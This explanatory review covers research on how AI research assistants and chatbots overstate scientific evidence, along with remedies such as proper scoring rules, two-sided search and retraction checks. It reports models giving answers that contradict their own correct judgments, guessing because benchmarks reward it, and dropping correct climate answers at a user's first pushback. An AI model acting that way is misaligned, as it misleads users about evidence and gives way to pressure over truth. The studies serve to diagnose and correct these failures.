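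HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots answered confidently throughout, gave few caveats, and refused only twice.

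Half is too high a figure for everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which BMJ Group notes may have overstated the problem. According to BMJ Group's release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but this would leave only about 20 for the other four chatbots combined. That is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that the five did not differ significantly in quality, so the 29 may include answers from the milder category.

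Two small tests give some idea of how newer chatbots perform. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which covers a wrist injury, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, though no answer was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* still found invented references, at rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither test used Tiller's questions, so the results don't measure how much chatbots have improved on those questions.

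### Do the results hold for the models of 2026?

AI assistants still tend to exaggerate the papers they read, but the old percentages don't carry over to current models. Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment on 2026 models, and the figures for spin and leading questions also describe older systems. Newer studies measure something slightly different, and arguably closer to how people now use assistants.

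Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined long reports with citations. They call a claim *smoothed* if some of the evidence supports it but the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One AI agent searched all the documents that a report cited for evidence in favour of each main claim, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third model then scored the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the claim was materially misleading. These are the results for about 65 research questions, with 400 to 450 claims per system:

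| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents. The pattern was similar on three other sets of questions. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the sampled scores of 3 or more. Two human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other.

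One smoothed claim was about how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge. The report said protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its own sources included evidence that freezing works. Other smoothed claims combined separate findings into a conclusion nobody had tested, or used phrases like "definitively proves".

Claude models stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 summaries, but here the two Claude systems smoothed about twice as many claims as the two from OpenAI. A model's good record in summarising single abstracts is little evidence of how faithfully it will write a report from dozens of documents.

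Part of the trouble is that the assistants barely read what they cited. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest they relied on short extracts from the search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full documents, along with instructions to match each claim to its evidence:

| Condition | Luna, claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5, claims scoring 3 or more |
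|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Unlike the request for accuracy in the 2025 experiment, these instructions did not backfire, and they worked much better when the models had the full text. The improved reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals.

An assistant can also exaggerate how much research already exists. Zyskind (2026) tested this in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* with 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the correct answer was that nobody had yet studied the question. Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question normally and also gave a separate yes-or-no judgment based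 on the same retrieved papers.

In the separate judgments, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its normal answers stated this plainly. The gap was smaller for the other five systems, but still at least 30 percentage points for each. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol's normal answer began "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had tested different privacy settings with a much longer history of decisions. In its separate judgment, GPT-6 Sol classified the question as unstudied.

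The normal answers often overstated what a cited paper had done. Of 43 claims that a paper fully or almost fully answered one of the 40 questions, 34 were wrong. The models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. Similarly, models could identify spin and still fail to account for it in their ratings. Across 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged the papers better but had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers (a correlation of 0.81).

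Zyskind used AI models to label the answers, and all 40 questions come from one fast-moving field where closely related papers are common. A hedged answer can also be appropriate, since a researcher needs to know about close earlier work. But these hedges obscured a conclusion that the model could state correctly when asked.

Building the answer from the separate judgment and paper checks, using a fixed template, raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems read the same papers, telling them to state their judgment first raised the share only from 52% to 63%, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered.

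## Why do models overstate, and can training correct it?

Zyskind's experiment showed that a model can judge the evidence correctly and still overstate it, so ignorance of the evidence can't be the whole cause. Other pressures come from the text a model learns from, the human ratings developers use to refine it, the tests they use to compare models, and the user's replies. Researchers have good evidence that these pressures exist but know much less about how much each one contributes.

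### A literature that leans positive

Chauhan has tried to put numbers on the first of these. The *null result gap* is the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when someone repeats the study. For psychology, Chauhan calculates it as

0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and got the original result in about 36% of them. The 0.92 is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Scheel and colleagues found a figure of 96% in ordinary psychology papers. A repeat study can miss a real effect, so 0.56 is probably an overestimate of how much of the literature is wrong. The paper's estimates for drug discovery (0.60) and cancer biology (0.35) are even rougher.

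Chauhan then asks what happens when an automated research system searches this literature, writes up what it finds and has another model evaluate the result. Each stage gets a multiplier for how strongly it favours positive evidence, and their product is the *amplification index*:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

Chauhan chose these multipliers after reading related studies, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The 1.4 for search rests partly on Franco's finding that researchers published strong results far more often than null ones. But that difference has already shaped the literature, so the null result gap includes it and the index counts it twice. The 1.3 for writing rests on Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, which measured how broad the summaries were, not how positive. The 1.2 for evaluation rests on AI judges' preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first,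 which could favour a null result as easily as a positive one.

The paper also defines the index as the product, 2.18, but later uses the term for that product multiplied by the gap, 1.22. If 36% of hypotheses hold up, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if the literature presents every hypothesis as a success. Chauhan explains that 1.22 is an index, not a probability, and describes the system as "saturated". But even the paper's most cautious multipliers, 1.1 at each stage, would raise the gap from 0.56 to 0.75, which is also impossible.

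It is more sensible to apply the 2.18 to the odds. A literature that is 92% positive has odds of 11.5 to 1, which would become about 25 to 1, or 96%. The gap would grow only from 0.56 to 0.60, because the literature has little room to become more positive. Most of the gap would therefore exist before the assistant does anything. Chauhan warns that it could widen over time if AI-written papers enter the literature that later systems learn from. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers publish a smaller share of their projects when AI helps them find promising ones faster. Null results would probably be among the projects they drop.

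Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained on error-free text can still produce false statements, so cleaning up the literature would not be enough. In the first stage of training, a model can learn grammar because it follows patterns, and the capitals of countries because they appear often. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model needs to have memorised it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to make up an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays.

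That result describes a simplified setting, without a search engine or any later training, but it suggests why models may get the details of studies wrong. The sample size of an obscure trial may appear in a single paper, while the claim that the drug works appears in hundreds. Kalai and colleagues did not test scientific claims, so this is only an analogy.

### What human raters reward

Developers then refine the model using human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answer a rater will choose. They adjust the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this preference. The assistant can then score higher by making up a plausible answer than by admitting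 it doesn't know.

People don't always prefer the bolder claim, however. Readers in the 2026 experiment by Peters and colleagues mostly favoured cautious wording, but they were judging single sentences from papers. The raters whose feedback is used to train models choose between whole answers to a question, where a plain "yes" may look more helpful. Kalai and colleagues do cite evidence that human feedback makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

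### Tests that reward guessing

The best-developed explanation is that the tests, or benchmarks, developers use to choose between models reward guessing. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure of an answer will score higher on average by giving it.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60, and both have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. One admits when it doesn't know and the other always guesses:

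| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy score | Score if errors cost 1 point | Score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

The guesser wins on accuracy despite its 30 false answers. A penalty for errors reverses the order, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

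p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points therefore makes it worth answering only when the model is more than 75% sure, and a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up information. The team proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can judge whether to guess. They want this built into the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test would do little if every other test rewarded guessing.

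*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows the problem in real models. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the questions stated how they would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model.

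The team also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right. A developer who chose models by accuracy would therefore have rejected the remedy.

Some researchers doubt that any scoring system can remove such errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. These claims can both be true, because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include declining to answer.

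The scoring argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the overstatement in scientific answers comes from them. The experiment on four models changed the scoring and the prompts but did not retrain any of the models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out errors of degree, which are the errors Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries. For example, a summary that turns "lowered blood pressure in 400 adults" into "lowers blood pressure" would probably pass as correct under either scoring system.

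### Giving way to the user

An assistant that starts with the right answer may still abandon it. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) describes a report on how reliably AI models handle climate science, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine datasets and in 13 languages. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right, but only 71% to 77% when they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, which is much closer to what a research assistant does.

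The researchers also challenged correct answers from 15 of the models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts and finally offered fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model changed at least some of its correct answers, and some eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

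About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all challenges. If accuracy fell by about a third and 80% of that drop came at the first objection, then models abandoned roughly a quarter of their correct answers at that point. They kept most of their correct answers even when shown the fabricated evidence.

The timing matters because changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. A model that can't check sources might fairly become less certain when a user describes a new study, but a user who only says "I don't think that's right" gives it almost no reason to doubt a well-established fact. A fuller test would also have users point out wrong answers, since a model that never changed its answers would pass this one.

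The experiment doesn't show why models yield. Human feedback is a likely cause, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes. The same preference could explain the one-sided replies to leading questions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found.

### How to reward an honest probability

Training caused some of these problems, so different training might correct them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are fairly good at estimating their own chances of being right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Training could build on this ability, but developers need a way to score those estimates that doesn't encourage exaggeration.

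*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true. If an assistant gives 100 claims a probability of 80%, about 80 of them should be true. The *Brier score* measures the quality of such estimates by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For a claim given a probability of 90%:

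- if the claim is true, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if the claim is false, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what it actually believes. Suppose an assistant believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If it says 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it claims to be certain, the expected score is 0.30, and if it retreats to 50%, the score is 0.25. In general, if the belief is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

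(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part is unavoidable uncertainty, and the first part vanishes only when p equals q.

This works because the score squares the distance between the probability and the outcome. Scoring by the distance alone would train an assistant to exaggerate, because an honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty would get a better (lower) score of 0.30.

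To be useful, an assistant has to be well calibrated and also give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. If half of a set of claims are true, an assistant that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader tell which ones are true. A common measure of how well an assistant separates true claims from false ones is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

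### A test on 96,000 biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to real experimental results. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training hypotheses and 6,000 test hypotheses, divided equally among three areas of biology. The hypotheses state that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell, that a cancer cell depends on a particular gene to grow, or that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction.

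For each hypothesis, the model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in different cells. A result might include an effect size and a p-value. The model then states the probability that the hypothesis is supported. The researchers withhold the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis and use its result as the correct answer. They selected the hypotheses so that half are supported.

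Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Both models were too sceptical of the hypotheses, giving them probabilities that were too low on average. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, which can mislead because the word usually suggests staying too close to 50%.

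The models also overreacted to individual results. The researchers revealed the evidence one piece at a time and compared each change in a model's odds with the change that the outcomes justified. They summarised the comparison as a slope, where 1 means that the changes are the right size on average and anything below 1 means that they are too large. Every model was below 1. The worst was the open model Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, with a slope of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, but less. The models mostly raised their estimates after supportive results and lowered them after contrary ones.

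A model that starts out too sceptical can overreact to evidence and still end up with too low an estimate. Suppose half the hypotheses are supported, but a model starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It then sees a supportive result that should double the odds, but it quadruples them to 1 to 1, or 50%. A well-calibrated model would have started at 50% and moved to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

The low starting point may partly result from how the benchmark was built. The original datasets contain unequal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, and a scientist with no other information might reasonably expect most drugs not to affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. The overreaction is harder to explain this way, because the researchers compared changes made from similar starting points.

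### What the training achieved

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the 96,000 hypotheses and called the resulting models Ibis0. Two versions state a probability in words, one directly and one after written reasoning. Their reward was 1 minus the Brier score. The third, a classifier, outputs only a number and was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

All three beat the constant 50% forecast in every area. The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, and the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.820. The versions that give a probability in words were better calibrated. Their probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 0.032, compared with 0.066 for the classifier. Reasoning before answering gave no advantage after training.

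The version that answers directly also came closest to changing its forecasts by the right amount in response to evidence, with a slope of 0.89, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. The classifier made the best overall forecasts but still overreacted badly to single results. An assistant that reads papers one after another needs to forecast well and to adjust by the right amount after each result, and a developer choosing by Brier score alone would have picked the wrong model for that job.

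These gains don't show that Ibis0 is better at science than Opus 5, because Ibis0 was trained on 96,000 examples of this exact task. A fairer test is how well the training carries over to an unfamiliar area. When the team trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 70.0% of the fully trained version's performance on the Brier score for the drug data, but only 26.3% for the genetic variants. Calibration carried over but ranking did not, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration may be partly due to the study's design, because half the hypotheses in every area were supported. A model that had only learned this proportion would look well calibrated in all three areas.

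The team also used Ibis0 to choose which experiment to look at next. Ibis0 calculated how much each possible result would be expected to reduce uncertainty, and gained about 2.5 times as much information from the first experiment as the best frontier model did when simply asked to choose. That comparison favours Ibis0, because its own classifier version measured the information gained. On a more neutral measure, belief in the correct conclusion, its advantage over Opus 5 was slight. When the team simply asked Ibis0 to choose, it did no better than the untrained models, so the benefit depended on calculating explicitly.

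Another limitation of EDB-Bio is that it gives inconclusive and informative null results the same label. "Unsupported" means that the held-out experiment missed a fixed threshold, which in two of the three areas includes a p-value. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to predict whether an experiment will reach the threshold rather than to judge whether an effect exists.

### From probabilities to prose

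In the experiments on summaries and spin, models turn narrow findings into broad ones and rate treatments too highly when an abstract is worded favourably. In EDB-Bio, however, they gave the biological hypotheses too little credit. Differences between the tasks could explain this apparent contradiction. In EDB-Bio, the model has to predict a result it hasn't seen from brief entries of numbers, with no author's interpretation attached, whereas a summary starts from a result that its authors have usually presented as a success.

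Overreaction may connect the two, since a model that gives too much weight to each result could be too sceptical before it reads anything and too confident after reading one favourable paper. Nobody has tested whether the models that overreact most in EDB-Bio also write the most exaggerated summaries, though doing so would be fairly easy.

A model's wording can also imply a different probability from the one it states. The Brier reward improved Ibis0's stated probabilities but didn't score how the model would describe the evidence to a reader. Zyskind's results suggest that better judgment alone won't fix the description, since the more capable models had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers. Developers could train the prose directly by asking readers what probability they take from an answer and applying the Brier score to that.

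Developers would also need trustworthy outcomes to train models on, because a proper scoring rule rewards predictions that match the recorded outcomes, even if those outcomes are biased. Suppose a developer used ordinary psychology papers, 96% of which report support for their first hypothesis. The best single probability to give every hypothesis would be 96%, for an average Brier score of about 0.04 (lower is better). In registered reports, where 44% of hypotheses were supported, always answering 96% would score about 0.52, twice as bad as always answering 50%. Training would have taught the model to reproduce publication bias by rewarding it for being well calibrated to the published results.

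EDB-Bio avoids much of this problem for drugs and gene dependency because those data come from large screens that record dull results as well as interesting ones. Its genetic data are more exposed to the problem because they come from a catalogue of published associations. For medicine and psychology, the best substitutes for such screens are regulators' files and registered reports, but there are far fewer of them.

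## How can the search step find null results and contrary evidence?

Even a well-calibrated assistant will give a one-sided answer if its search returns only favourable papers. Journal searches can't find unpublished results, and ordinary searches also tend to miss many null results that are available in print, in trial registries or in regulators' files. Most remedies are fairly simple, though few have been thoroughly tested.

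### Why favourable papers come up first

Many search tools convert the query and each paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's. Chauhan argues that a query worded like a hypothesis will be closer to abstracts that support it, because papers with null results often use different language. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) instead argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds papers that mention X and Y, whether they confirm the claim, refute it or study something else. If they are right, the search adds no bias but passes on the bias already in the literature. Neither Chauhan nor Rasheed's team tested these accounts.

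There is better evidence that null results are missing from the parts of a paper that databases search. In *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) looked for studies of diesel exhaust and bladder cancer that had followed groups of people over time. Such studies often cover many diseases and mention only a few in the abstract, so the team searched for diesel and any kind of cancer, then read the full texts. They found 28 articles with a result for bladder cancer. Only 12 mentioned the bladder in the title, abstract or keywords, so a search for bladder cancer would have missed the other 16.

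Pooling the 12 articles gave a risk ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.97 to 1.25), meaning a 10% higher risk among exposed people. With all 28, the ratio was 1.03 (0.96 to 1.11). Duyx and colleagues call this *abstract reporting bias*. Their example doesn't show how large the bias usually is, because they chose a topic where they expected to find it and neither estimate is statistically significant. The original researchers weren't at fault, since they reported the results in full. PubMed's human indexers didn't help, probably because they can use a general term such as "cancer" for an article that covers more than three diseases.

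Ranking search results by citations can push null results down the list, and this would do much more harm in some fields than in others. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that positive studies of the plastics chemical bisphenol A were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones, and it cites a similar average across several mostly biomedical fields. The gap was far larger among eight trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA for stroke. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* reports that other papers cited the positive trials more than three times as often as the neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as the negative ones. But *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* reports no overall citation bias in that field. Only 8 of 126 meta-analyses showed a significant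 bias, close to the 5% expected by chance.

A further problem for deep research agents is that what they read first affects what they look for next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early supporting document can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting documents and stop before it finds any contrary evidence.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, found this kind of early commitment in BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search puzzles, where about 78% of failed searches went wrong while the agent was still choosing a direction. They had the agent write up to five hypotheses, search for evidence on each separately and compare the results. This raised one model's accuracy on a smaller version of the test from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached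 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once. The method was tested on puzzles rather than scientific reviews, but it would suit reviews if one of the hypotheses was always that the effect is close to zero.

### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

Xiao and colleagues also developed Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), a way to correct for a one-sided search. The agent can read documents from a fixed set, called the *candidate pool*. Each document has a score between −1 (against the claim) and +1 (for it), and CESS estimates the average score of the whole pool. The simplest estimate is the average over the documents the agent read, but this can be far off if it read mostly one side. *Ranking sensitivity* is how much an estimate changes when the search lists supporting documents first instead of opposing ones.

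The correction works much like the weighting of an opinion poll. In an invented pool of ten documents, five score +1 and five score −1, so the true average is 0. The search favours supporting documents: each has a 16% chance of being the agent's next choice, while each opposing document has a 4% chance. The documents read will average about 0.6. With no favouritism every document would have a 10% chance, so supporting documents turn up 1.6 times as often as they should and opposing ones 0.4 times as often. Dividing the scores by these numbers gives 0.625 for a supporting document and −2.5 for an opposing one. The agent picks a supporting document 80% of the time, so the expected result is

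0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0,

which is the true average.

But a single opposing document would give an estimate of −2.5, which is off the scale. CESS reduces this problem by having a model predict every document's score before the search begins. It then applies the weights only to the differences between the predicted and actual scores of the documents read, and moves the result partway back towards the average prediction. It also gives extra weight to later documents if the agent might have stopped before reaching them. If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, CESS gives a range, which is 0.2 wide when 10% of the pool is out of reach.

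Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, using two open models to search pools that held 3,169 studies in total. They also tested it with a public deep research agent on 36 debate claims, using the first two documents it selected in each run.

| Estimate | Reviews: average error | Reviews: ranking sensitivity | Public agent: average error | Public agent: ranking sensitivity |
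|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the average over documents read, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and ranking sensitivity by 39.4% on the review questions, and by 60.1% and 87.2% with the public agent. With the public agent, however, the predictions alone did nearly as well on error without using anything the agent had read. The review questions provide better evidence for the method, though the improvement in accuracy is modest. On those questions, the predictions alone were worse than the simple average, and CESS beat both.

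CESS corrects towards the documents in the pool, so it can't account for studies that nobody published. For the older antidepressants, even a perfect correction would only have recovered the misleadingly positive journal literature. In these tests, a small trial also counted as much as a large one, and the medical scores recorded the direction of a result but not its size.

CESS also requires each document's chance of selection, which commercial search engines don't provide. Xiao's team had to replace the public agent's search tool to get it. A developer without this information could still run a search twice, with the results in opposite orders, and check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusion.

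### Searching for both sides

A less demanding remedy is to search for the opposite of the claim as well. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had a language model write a negated version of each claim, searched with both versions and gave the evidence to five models to judge. On biomedical claims, with evidence from PubMed, this raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points from starting levels between 57% and 60%.

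Poor negations may partly explain why the gain was so small. For the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency increases homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, the model wrote "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both could be true. It reworded the claim that low birth weight causes 5% of deaths around birth as the claim that 95% have other causes, which means the same thing. A null result would contradict the B12 claim by finding no relationship, so queries such as "B12 homocysteine no association" or "ego depletion failed replication" seem more promising. Biswas and Uzuner did not report a separate test of such queries.

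### Reading past the abstract

An assistant would have to search full texts to find the 16 articles that an ordinary search would have missed in Duyx's example. Huang, Hu and colleagues built a system that does this (*Large Knowledge Model*, 2026). A language model reads each paper and extracts its claims, the reasoning behind them and their weak points into a database of about 1.4 billion claims. On a benchmark that allowed 50 papers per claim, the system found 68% of the known contradicting evidence, compared with 47% for the benchmark's released results. For supporting evidence, the figures were 76% and 34%.

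The gain was therefore about twice as large for supporting evidence as for contradicting evidence. The older search had found contradicting evidence more easily than supporting evidence, so similarity search doesn't always favour papers that agree with the query. The new system differs from the old one in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reading full texts. The new system also tended to place the first relevant paper lower in the list.

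An assistant that has read the full text can also show the reader where each claim comes from. Rasheed and colleagues propose linking every important claim in a report to the passages that support or contradict it. They would measure how many claims have such links, whether the passages support the claims, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much work it takes to check. Disclosing conflicting evidence matters most for null results, because a report can omit them even when all its citations are accurate.

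*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a format that makes missing contrary evidence easier to notice. For each claim, the system returns one set of supporting passages and one set of refuting passages, and it can decline to give a verdict. It also distinguishes a refuted claim from an *ungrounded* one, which may be true but has no support in the documents found. An assistant needs this distinction to avoid confusing a finding of no effect with a failure to find studies. But an empty set of refuting passages may only mean that the search was poor.

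### Matching papers to registered trials

In medicine, an assistant can start from registered trials and look for their results by searching journals for each trial's identification number. When it finds the paper, it can compare the paper's main outcome with the one in the registry and warn the reader if they differ. Regulators' reviews, like those Turner's team used, are more useful where they exist, because they contain results as well as plans.

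Elicit, a commercial research assistant, can search the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Elicit's *Searching for Clinical Trials* describes a filter for trials with results in the registry. To find missing evidence, a user needs the opposite: completed trials without results. But a list of those would include false alarms, because the guide warns that many completed trials may have results in journals that the registry doesn't link to. It also warns that the registry may under-represent trials outside the United States. The assistant should therefore look for a journal paper before it reports a gap:

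> Two registered trials of this drug, with 310 patients in total, ended more than three years ago. I found no results for either one in the registry or in the journals I searched.

The assistant shouldn't count these trials as null results, since the researchers may just be slow. But missing results can be a sign that a trial wasn't positive. Of the 23 older antidepressant trials that never reached a journal, the FDA had judged only one positive. Statistical methods that try to correct for missing trials can also use a count of them.

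Conference programmes also list studies, including some in fields without good registries. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* summarises 425 reports that followed up 307,028 conference abstracts in medicine and health. Researchers eventually published only 37% of the studies in full, and 60% of the randomised trials.

### Checking for retractions

Searches can also return papers that an assistant shouldn't rely on. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, and raised only 28 false alarms among 34,070 other articles. The models worked offline, but an assistant with a search engine can look up a paper's status.

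Many assistants didn't flag retracted papers in 2025. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. This was a strict standard, because the tools also had to give the reason for the retraction, and three tools designed for research, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, didn't meet it for any paper. But Consensus also included 6 of the 15 papers in its topic overviews without a warning, and SciSpace included 8. In an MIT Technology Review test (reposted by beSpacific) that used 21 retracted papers, Elicit cited 5, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17.

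The tools may well have improved since then, and this problem is easier to fix than most. Retraction Watch and Crossref keep records of retractions, so an assistant can check every paper before citing it. The assistant should still mention a retracted paper if the user asks about it or is likely to have heard of it.

Chauhan proposes scoring assistants on whether they warn readers about retracted papers. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that cite a retracted paper without a warning, so one such citation among 20 gives 0.95. Retractions are rare enough that an assistant that never checked for them might often score about 0.998, so a useful test would have to concentrate on topics with many retracted papers.

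### Counting the same data once

An assistant that counts papers can mistake repeated analyses of the same data for agreement between independent studies. If four papers find a link between a food and a disease in the same 5,000 nurses, and a fifth finds no link in a different group of people, the datasets are evenly split even though most of the papers report a link.

Elicit (2025) says its software detects when a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article describe the same study. Papers on the nurses would be harder to match because they might have different titles, authors and outcomes, so an assistant would need to compare cohort names, dates and sample sizes. CESS allows lower weights for documents that share a source, but Xiao and colleagues weighted all documents equally in their tests.

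AI-written papers could make this problem worse. Chauhan describes a loop in which one AI system cites another's untested claim as evidence, and the claim later reappears as if someone had confirmed it. To catch this, an assistant has to check whether the citations lead back to an experiment.

### Databases of null results

These measures won't find experiments that left no public record. Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search, where each entry gives the hypothesis, method, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, preregistration and source. The confidence interval is especially important because it shows whether a null result is informative or inconclusive. Chauhan also proposes that developers of automated research systems disclose what share of the findings in their database are null or negative.

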